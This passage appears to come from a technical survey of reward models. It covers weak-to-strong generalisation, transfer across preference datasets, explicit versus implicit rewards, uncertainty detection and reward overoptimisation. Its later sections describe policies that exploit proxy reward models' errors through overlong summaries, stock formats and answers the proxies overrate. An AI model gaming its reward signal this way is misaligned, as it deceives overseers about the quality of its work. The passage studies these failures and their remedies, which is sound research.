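The more a student model disagrees with the weaker teacher model that labeled its training data, the more it must have improved on that teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this kind of result to models that predict probabilities. For classification, it concludes that the main limits on the student are the teacher's accuracy and calibration, and training too long on the teacher's labels.

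The assumption that $f$ is among the functions the student can learn expresses the hopeful view mathematically. It may hold less well for preferences than for sentiment, since people's choices between chat answers depend on accuracy, tone, length and much else. The inequality also averages over the training distribution, so it gives no guarantee on other data.

The same limit applies to the experiment by Burns and colleagues. They tested their student models on held-out examples from the same tasks, so they measured generalisation beyond flawed labels but not beyond familiar answers. They also note that the models' pretraining data included plenty of human-level work, which may have made human-level performance unusually easy to elicit. There may be no comparable supply of text showing superhuman performance. Human raters' errors may also be easier for a future model to imitate than small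 models' errors were for these students.

### Testing the gains on other datasets

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the missing test in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, training weak teachers and strong students on one preference dataset and testing both on others that neither had seen. One teacher-student pair used Meta's Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the other used Alibaba's Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion. Three datasets covered helpfulness (Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, HelpSteer3, and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4), and three covered harmlessness (Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL).

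Write $A_m(S,E)$ for the student's accuracy on dataset $E$ after training on dataset $S$, and $A_w(S,E)$ for the teacher's. Le and colleagues use three measures, where $T$ is an unseen dataset:

$$\mathrm{WRG} = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S), \qquad \mathrm{AOG} = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T),$$

$$\mathrm{NTS} = \mathrm{AOG} - \max(0, -\mathrm{WRG}).$$

The first is the student's gain over its teacher on the source dataset, and the second is its gain on the unseen dataset. The net transfer score is the second gain minus any loss on the source dataset.

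All three measures compare the student with its teacher, so a positive value does not mean the student is accurate. After training on HelpSteer3, the Llama teacher was 74.0% accurate on HelpSteer3 and 53.0% accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The student trained on the teacher's labels scored higher on both, at 75.7% and 54.4%, but its accuracy on the Anthropic data was still only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

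Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset shifts the model's internal states towards that dataset's peculiarities. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and, during training, penalizes the student in proportion to the squared distance between the two models' final-layer states on each answer. In the Llama example, ANCHOR raised the student's accuracy to 77.6% on HelpSteer3 and 61.2% on Anthropic's data. Stopping training early or allowing smaller updates also helped, but less.

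Across all settings, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. This count slightly overstates the evidence because many of the wins are counted twice. The net transfer score equals the plain gain whenever the student has not lost accuracy in its original setting, which was always true for ANCHOR. Two of the 41 are also ties based on an ANCHOR result that is lower in the paper's full accuracy table, and ANCHOR would lose both with the lower figure.

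The accuracy lost even with good labels matters more for predictors in general. Le and colleagues found that strong models trained on the source dataset's own labels were 5.2 points less accurate on the target dataset than strong models trained on the target's labels. Replacing the source's own labels with a weak teacher's lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points with ordinary training and 0.2 points with ANCHOR. The change of dataset therefore reduced accuracy far more than the weak labels did.

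The average loss was much larger for helpfulness data (8.4 points) than for harmlessness data (2.0 points), as calculated from the accuracy table. Training on data from the target distribution did not always give the highest accuracy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained on either of the other harmlessness datasets beat those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. The Llama model trained on RAIL, for example, scored 96.5%, compared with 89.3% for the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF.

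No method achieved a positive net transfer score when Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3 were tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The weak teacher was 59.4% accurate. The ordinary student matched it, but the student with the confidence term scored 57.9% and the ANCHOR student 56.8%. Changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to did not help. A fourth method, in which the strong model writes out reasons and the weak one picks the label, reached 67.6%, but its accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell almost 12 points below the teacher's. The strong model trained on HelpSteer3's human labels scored 58.4% on Anthropic's data, also below the weak teacher, so flaws in the teacher's labels can't be the main cause of the poor transfer. The confidence term also produced students worse than their teachers in both model families when they were trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data and tested on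 RAIL.

### From older to newer answers

HelpSteer3's answers came from 2024 models and Anthropic's from 2022 models, so the failed Qwen transfer went from newer data to older data. Tests in this direction are poor evidence about accuracy on stronger outputs, because the predictor has already trained on better answers than the ones it judges. Training on older data and testing on newer data is closer to judging the outputs of stronger systems.

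The helpfulness datasets have a fairly clear order: Anthropic's from 2022, UltraFeedback from 2023, then HelpSteer3. The table below averages Le and colleagues' results over the two model families. The accuracies are for strong models trained on each dataset's own labels. The last two columns give the weakly supervised student's gain over its teacher, in points.

| Trained on → tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy if trained on the test dataset | Gain, ordinary training | Gain, ANCHOR |
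|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Older to newer* | | | | |
| Anthropic → UltraFeedback | 73.4% | 77.4% | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic → HelpSteer3 | 66.6% | 79.3% | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 | 70.5% | 79.3% | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| *Newer to older* | | | | |
| UltraFeedback → Anthropic | 63.8% | 72.0% | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 72.7% | 77.4% | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic | 59.7% | 72.0% | 0.7 | 2.8 |

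A predictor trained on comparisons from 2022 was nearly 13 points less accurate on answers from 2024 than one trained on 2024 answers, which is a good argument for adding newer models' outputs to the training data. But predictors lose about as much accuracy going from newer answers to older ones (8.4 points on average) as from older to newer (8.5 points). If the strength of the answers were the main problem, the loss from older to newer should be clearly larger.

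Other differences between the datasets probably explain much of the loss. The preferred answers average 56 tokens in Anthropic's data and 389 in HelpSteer3. The prompts and the labelling also differ. For example, a predictor trained on crowdworkers' preferences in Anthropic's data is tested on GPT-4's preferences in UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate these causes.

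The last two columns partly support the hopeful view. In every older-to-newer test, the strong student was clearly more accurate than its weak teacher, even with ordinary training. In the transfer from Anthropic's data to HelpSteer3, ordinary students trained on a weak teacher's labels were slightly more accurate than models trained on human labels. A stronger pretrained model seems to help with newer answers, but not enough to make up for the change of dataset.

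ANCHOR adds 2.9 points to the student's average gain in the newer-to-older tests, but only about 0.3 points in the older-to-newer ones. Most of its advantage on helpfulness therefore comes from the newer-to-older tests, which are less informative about accuracy on stronger models' outputs.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found a similar symmetry in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, which trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on several datasets. The model trained on Anthropic's data was 13.8 points less accurate on UltraFeedback than the one trained on UltraFeedback, which was in turn 12.4 points less accurate on Anthropic's data than the one trained on it. On Chatbot Arena votes from 2023, however, a model trained on UltraFeedback did as well as one trained on those votes, at about 74%. UltraFeedback is about as old as the Arena votes and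 much larger, so a model trained on a large, varied dataset can apparently be as accurate on another source as a model trained on that source.

A larger predictor does not reliably narrow the gap between accuracy on held-out data and accuracy on other datasets. When Lin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and increased the predictor from 2 billion to 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 82.5% on held-out data and from 65.6% to 69.0% on other datasets, so the gap grew from 11.9 points to 13.5. When they trained on Anthropic's data, the gap shrank from 6.7 points to 3.4.

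### Explicit and implicit reward models

Two predictors can learn from the same comparisons and still generalise differently, depending on how they calculate the score. The reward models so far have been explicit ones, with an added layer that outputs a number. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, trains the policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The trained policy then defines an implicit reward,

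$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is high if training has made an answer more probable.

Lin and colleagues found explicit and implicit models about equally accurate on held-out data, where explicit models were more accurate in 52% of comparisons between the two. On other datasets, explicit models were more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and implicit models were on average 3 points less accurate. The team also kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced the answers with new ones from Llama 3 models, which GPT-4 labelled in the original way. This test comes closest of all of them to changing only the model that writes the answers, and explicit models did better there too.

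An implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues trained implicit models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The models told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time but never wrote a correct route. This refutes the common explanation that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

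Their own explanation concerns how each training step spreads to other answers. Suppose the model's internal states $h$ stay fixed and only its final layer learns. One step on a pair with chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$ changes the explicit score of some other answer $\bar{y}$ to prompt $\bar{x}$ by

$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \big\rangle,$$

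where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the probability the model had given to the wrong choice. The score rises if the other answer's internal state resembles that of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one. Since internal states capture meaning to a large extent, a lesson about one wording carries over to others.

The implicit reward also depends on the particular words in an answer. A language model has a separate row of weights for each token. When answers are one token long, training the model to prefer "Yes" over "No" raises the output of the "Yes" row relative to that of the "No" row. This training doesn't change the rows for "Sure" and "Never", so the implicit rewards of those two answers stay equal and accuracy on that pair stays at 50%. Razin and colleagues prove this for any two tokens missing from the training answers.

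Implicit models can be less accurate than chance on longer answers. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four phrasings of agreement over four phrasings of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. Explicit models ranked all the paraphrases correctly. Implicit models ranked all the original phrasings correctly but were only about 2% accurate on the paraphrases. This can happen because making one phrasing more probable can make others less probable, including those with the same meaning.

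Implicit models are not always the worse choice, however. After training on UltraFeedback, the average accuracies over six language models were:

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Explicit models handled new wording better, but implicit models were almost 10 points more accurate on new subjects. Razin and colleagues don't establish why. A stronger model's answers may differ in both wording and substance, so these results don't show which kind of model would judge them better.

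In the same experiments, held-out accuracy was a very poor guide to accuracy on other tasks for explicit models trained on mathematics. They scored 97.1% on held-out mathematics problems but 50.5% on general chat and code.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A drop in accuracy would do less harm if the predictor came with a warning when its inputs were unlike its training data. LeVine and colleagues tried a simple warning called the energy score, which they borrowed from image classification. For two answers with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ it is

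$$S = -\log\left(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}\right),$$

and a high value marks the pair as unfamiliar. The method needs only the reward model's scores, so it works even if the developer of that model has not released the training data.

The energy score detected translated text moderately well. Given one pair with translated summaries and one in English, it identified the translated pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 63% when only the posts were translated and 77% when both posts and summaries were. The score is weak at flagging individual pairs. When only the summaries were translated, a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified about 71% of the other.

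The method also tends to flag pairs of answers that the reward model rates as bad. High outputs from an image classifier mean that a picture resembles the training examples of some class, but high outputs from a reward model mean that an answer is good. Two answers that score 3 and 2 have an energy score of −3.3, while two that score −4 and −5 have one of 3.7, although the predicted preference is 73% in both cases. This problem matters more for stronger models. If a stronger model's answers scored 6 and 5, their energy score would be −6.3, and the method would treat them as more familiar than either pair, even if the reward model had badly overrated them.

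Later methods estimate the predictor's uncertainty more directly. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty because people may disagree about a pair of responses from uncertainty because the training data may contain nothing like it. A better judge can't remove real disagreement, so the method uses only the second kind to decide when to consult one. It estimates this uncertainty from the pair's distance to the training data and sends the most uncertain pairs to a strong language model.

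*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, has the reward model give each answer a range instead of a single score. If A's score is between 2.5 and 3.5 and B's is between 1.5 and 2.5, A's lead is between 0 and 2, which puts the chance that people prefer A between 50% and 88%. A developer could then choose not to act on pairs whose range is too wide.

It is not yet clear which uncertainty estimate to trust. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compared several on three preference datasets. Most existing methods selected predictions that were more reliable than randomly chosen ones, but their performance varied with the dataset and the measure.

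Two signs that a reward model may be inaccurate, distance from its training data and disagreement within an ensemble, can also contradict each other. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained with DPO under stronger and weaker constraints to stay close to their starting point. The more tightly constrained policies wrote answers closer to the reward model's training data, as measured by its internal states, but an ensemble of reward models disagreed more about those answers.

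Even if a developer could detect unfamiliar answers perfectly, deciding how to treat them would still be difficult. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on a policy's ordinary answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and best-of-n selection then lowers those answers' scores. This makes sense if unusual answers are mostly flawed ones that the reward model overrates. With a stronger model, though, the unusual answers may include the best ones, and the penalty would favour answers that resemble the old model's. For a stronger model's outputs, the network's errors are more useful for choosing which pairs of answers to send to people to judge.

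## Optimising against a fixed predictor: the 2022 scaling study and its successors

None of the tests on translated text or other teams' datasets involved optimisation. Measuring its effect requires optimising a policy well past the point where a developer would want to stop, and tracking the quality of its answers throughout. Human judgement is too expensive for this, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human judges. Most later work on overoptimisation builds on their 2022 study, which also includes a small test of the effect of using a larger policy.

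### The experiment

The gold evaluator was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. The team produced 100,000 comparisons this way, held out 10%, and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. These models are called proxies because they stand in for the gold evaluator. The team left out two even smaller proxies because they barely beat chance.

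The team then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold evaluator. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 is about one standard deviation better than the starting policy's average answer.

The KL divergence from the starting policy served as the measure of how far each method had gone. Its unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. For best-of-n, it follows from n alone. Rank all the answers the policy might give to a prompt by proxy score, and let $u$ be the share of answers that rank below a given one. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, it has the density $nu^{n-1}$, which is also the factor by which selection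 changes that answer's probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ under the new density,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Best-of-16 is 1.8 nats from the starting policy, best-of-1,000 is 5.9 and best-of-60,000 is 10. (If the policy often repeats itself, so that answers tie, the true divergence is lower.)

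### The two curves and their peaks

In both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. A higher $a$ means faster gains, and a higher $b$ means the gains erode sooner.

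For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score is $a - 2bd$. It is zero at $d = a/(2b)$, where the gold score is $a^2/(4b)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\log d - b$. It is zero at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the gold score is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

As an illustration, take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$. Best-of-n then gives:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
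| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The curve is quite flat near its peak. Best-of-16 obtains 90% of the possible gain, and a developer who draws 150 times as many samples as the peak requires loses only a quarter of it. In the reinforcement learning formula, the same coefficients put the peak at $d = e^3$, or about 20, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 403 nats. This shows how much more slowly the logarithmic curve bends, but it isn't a comparison of the two methods, because their real coefficients differ.

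The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. The team chose it after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is weaker because it has infinite slope at $d = 0$, where the team acknowledges that it probably doesn't hold.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a reason why gains should be at most proportional to $d$. Suppose that quality is normally distributed among the starting policy's answers, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard inequality from information theory then limits the average gain $\Delta$ of any policy at KL divergence $K$. For every positive number $t$,

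$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, or about $1.41\,\sigma d$. Even a perfect predictor could not exceed this limit. The limit also confirms that the reinforcement learning formula must fail near $d = 0$, where it predicts a gain of more than $1.41\,\sigma$ per unit of $d$.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Independent noise in the proxy only slows the rise of the gold score. They think the fall comes mostly from answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

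### What KL divergence leaves out

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and to overoptimise. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to quality, such as swapping synonyms, and these changes add to the divergence. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows much more optimisation with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning.

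The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to get the same gain in the gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

Developers usually add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, partly to prevent overoptimisation. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, because policies trained with it scored no higher at any given KL divergence than policies trained without it. The team ran most experiments without a penalty and warns that this result may depend on its training settings.

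### Larger predictors and more comparisons

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimise. The best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, one value of $a$ fit all proxies, and only $b$ changed, falling as the proxies got larger.

A modest fall in $b$ greatly raises the peak gold score in the reinforcement learning formula, because $b$ appears in an exponent in the expression for the peak. If $a$ stays at 1 and $b$ falls from 0.25 to 0.20, the peak rises from 5.0 to 10.9. In the best-of-n formula, the same change raises it only from 1 to 1.25.

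These results are for reward models that output a score, and a more capable generative judge may not benefit as much. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that better reasoning does not necessarily make an evaluator more robust to overoptimisation.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. The average validation loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000. A model that always guesses 50% has a loss of 0.693.

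Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues propose one. Their gold evaluator has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter model and formed 300 pairs per prompt, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They ran best-of-n on new prompts with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached.

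This peak rose linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. When $M$ went from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grew by only 40%. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so it is less certain that this exact formula is right than that growth is very slow. The pattern also held after the team used random noise to change about a third of the labels.

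Their theory explains this with a second limit on the gain, alongside the one from KL divergence:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Comparisons provide information only about the answers in them, and $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. On average, at most $2pM$ of these are relevant to a new prompt, and the best of that many normally distributed values is only about $\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ standard deviations above average. The practical advice is to let the KL divergence grow no faster than $\log(pM)$.

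The theory explains the rise and the plateau, but not the fall. It assumes that the proxy score is the best estimate of quality that the comparisons allow, and optimising such an estimate produces a plateau. But real reward models systematically overrate some answers. The experiment also added comparisons by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so its results don't separate the effect of more data from that of more varied data.

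Fresh comparisons during training are another way to use more data. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and retrains the predictor at each one, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of

$$b\,d\log k.$$

In the example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, four stages would raise the gold score at $d = 20$ from 5 to about 12. This estimate assumes the coefficients stay the same at every stage and the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested.

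In the 2022 scaling study, the team also guessed that two proxies with the same validation loss (their loss on held-out data) would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this in best-of-1,000 selection. However, all these proxies had the same architecture and source of labels, so the result may not carry over to a more varied group, such as the ten reward models of Wen and colleagues.

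### The effect of policy size

Gao and colleagues also optimised a 6-billion-parameter policy and compared it with the 1.2-billion-parameter one. The results were similar with a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the team had expected the larger policy's to peak earlier because a more capable model might find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which measures how much the proxy overestimates the gold score, was also nearly the same. The larger policy moved more slowly, with a lower KL divergence after the same number of training steps.

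If a predictor exaggerates the gains of larger and smaller policies by the same amount, that is encouraging for anyone who wants to use an existing predictor on a stronger model. But if the real gain shrinks as the policy grows, a larger share of the apparent gain is false. Suppose the predictor exaggerates by 0.5 for both policies, and the true gains are 1.0 for the smaller one and 0.5 for the larger. The predicted gains are then 1.5 and 1.0, of which two thirds and one half are real. Optimising a stronger policy against the same predictor yields a smaller real gain, so a developer has less reason to optimise it hard.

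The study also tested only two policy sizes, too few to show a trend, and the larger policy was no bigger than the gold evaluator. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

### What the gold evaluator cannot measure

The main limitation of the 2022 study is that its gold evaluator is itself a learned predictor. It was trained on human comparisons and makes errors, but the experiment treats its scores as the truth. The results show how long a small predictor continues to agree with a larger one under optimisation. They do not show how often the larger one would disagree with people, or how often people would be wrong.

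The study used gold scores as its standard for answer quality. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selection returned the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 selection returned a sentence about potholes as structural weaknesses that let water damage passing vehicles, which had a higher gold score of 0.55.

When a policy exploits an error that the proxy and the gold evaluator share, its gold score rises, so the study does not register the error as overoptimisation. Both evaluators came from GPT-3 models, so they probably share some errors, and the team says that correlation between reward models is one reason the results might not transfer to real settings. The study therefore probably understates how much quality would fall in the judgement of people.

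### Ensembles of predictors

Combining several predictors may make it harder for a policy to exploit the mistakes of any one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this in a similar set-up with open models, using a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold evaluator with 7 billion and proxies with between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data, differing only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs, the team gave 25% of the comparisons the wrong label to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

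It tried three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_5$. The first takes the mean, and the second takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement,

$$\bar{r} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(r_i - \bar{r})^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the five proxies all give one answer a 3, and give another 6, 4, 3, 1 and 1. Both answers have a mean of 3. The variance of the second is 3.6, so a penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers its score to 1.2, and taking the lowest score lowers it to 1.

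The two conservative methods prevented overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, with or without label noise. Averaging the ensemble's scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies ended with gold scores about 30% higher than single proxies of that size when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the conservative methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to stop it altogether. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of the gain.

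The team also measured how much the proxies disagreed during training. When the policy trained on their mean score, the variance between them nearly tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5 times with noisy ones. With the disagreement penalty and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20%.

Disagreement between proxies can indicate unfamiliar outputs because the training data make the proxies score familiar answers similarly. On answers unlike anything in the data, their scores depend more on random initialisation and training order, so they differ more. A policy that optimises the mean score moves towards answers that at least one proxy overrates, and the others often score those answers lower.

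Agreement is much weaker evidence, because the proxies may all have made the same mistake. Write each proxy's score as

$$r_i = q + c + e_i,$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is an error that all of them share and $e_i$ is an independent error specific to one. Averaging $k$ proxies divides the variance of the specific errors by $k$ but leaves $c$ untouched. The disagreement between them also depends only on the $e_i$. If all five proxies give a worthless answer a 4, the variance is zero, there is no penalty, and the answer beats a sound one that they all score 3.

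### Shared errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied shared errors by pretraining five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times as a reward model, giving 25 predictors per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue and writing factually consistent summaries. The first two used human comparisons, and the third used human labels of whether one text follows from another.

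The 25 predictors were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But held-out accuracy did not show how much the predictors would differ in use. Two predictors from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time, at every size, for both Reddit summaries and dialogue. During reinforcement learning, their rankings of the policy's answers became less alike, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

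Predictors from the same pretraining run gave more similar scores than predictors from different runs, including on answers they overrated. When one predictor selected the best of n answers, others from the same run also scored the selected answer too highly, while those from different runs scored it much lower. This gap persisted at larger sizes. A second reward model built on the same pretrained model is therefore a poor independent check on the first. Eisenstein and colleagues raise this concern about the work of Bai and colleagues, who used one reward model to train a policy and another to measure the result.

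Ensembles of predictors from different pretraining runs generalised better than ensembles from a single run, and both did better than individual predictors. Neither kind fully stopped policies from exploiting the predictors' errors. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and dialogue policies overused stock answer formats. All the predictors in an ensemble rewarded these habits. They had learned from the same annotations, so a pattern in the annotations could mislead all of them.

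The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. In the more optimistic one, the wrong labels were random, and averaging over several predictors can help remove random errors. The gold evaluator supplied the remaining labels and also scored the results, so no systematic bias in the labels could count as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human judgements, which do have systematic biases, and examined what the policies wrote.

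Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that, because only score differences matter in the Bradley-Terry model, one member of an ensemble may score two answers 3 and 2 while another scores them −4 and −5. The lowest score then always comes from the second member, so the first has no influence on that prompt. They fix this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero.

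Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the falling gold curve with another family of models, and found that one reward model with three scoring layers performed about as well as three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists further variants, such as ensembles whose members differ only in small added sets of weights, and reward models whose weights are the average of several others. These methods save computation by sharing most of a pretrained model, so they are unlikely to catch errors that come from pretraining, as the more computationally intensive ensembles could.

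### Direct preference methods

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimisation and related methods are prone to overoptimisation, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of KL constraint. They used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset.

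For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the constraint was loose, most models did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline, so the models were not simply learning to write longer summaries.

The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The results therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show which formula describes it.

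Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a property of the training loss. The loss compares the preferred and rejected answers and doesn't directly limit the probability of any others. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the starting policy rates the first two equally, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote the other way. The loss is then lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. This is true if each has a probability of 50%, but also if each has almost none and nearly all the probability is on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a simple simulation with one comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to answers outside the data.

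A policy trained this way is also a preference predictor, through its implicit reward, so the team could compare its predictive accuracy with the quality of its summaries. The two had little or no relationship for two of the three methods. The third method showed a weak relationship, entirely because larger models were better at both. Among models of the same size, pairwise accuracy did not help predict which policy wrote better summaries.

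Some remedies change the penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that overoptimisation can make methods based on a KL penalty, including direct preference optimisation, need far more data than necessary. It replaces the penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient $C$ minus 1. This divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy makes a rare answer common, so it restrains the policy most where the data provide the least evidence. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that, under a weak constraint, all the earlier methods it tested overoptimised except the chi-squared method. Its own method, which reweights the training examples by importance, also avoided overoptimisation and stayed closer to the starting policy.

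In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and overoptimised almost at once, while the largest was less prone to overoptimisation and, with one method, showed almost no decline. These results don't show how a larger policy affects a fixed predictor, because in direct preference methods the policy and the predictor are the same network, and both grow together. The improvement could come from the larger predictor, since Gao and colleagues had already found that larger predictors withstand optimisation better.

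Few experiments have isolated that effect. Aouad and colleagues used only a 4-billion-parameter policy and did not train it against the proxies. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of how safety problems change with model size, still cites the two policies from 2022 as evidence that policy size has a weak effect. It also cites contrary experiments in which more capable agents often exploited misspecified rewards, earning higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards than less capable agents. A 2026 study of creative writing examines the question using larger language models as policies.

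## RewardBench 2: whether benchmark scores predict usefulness

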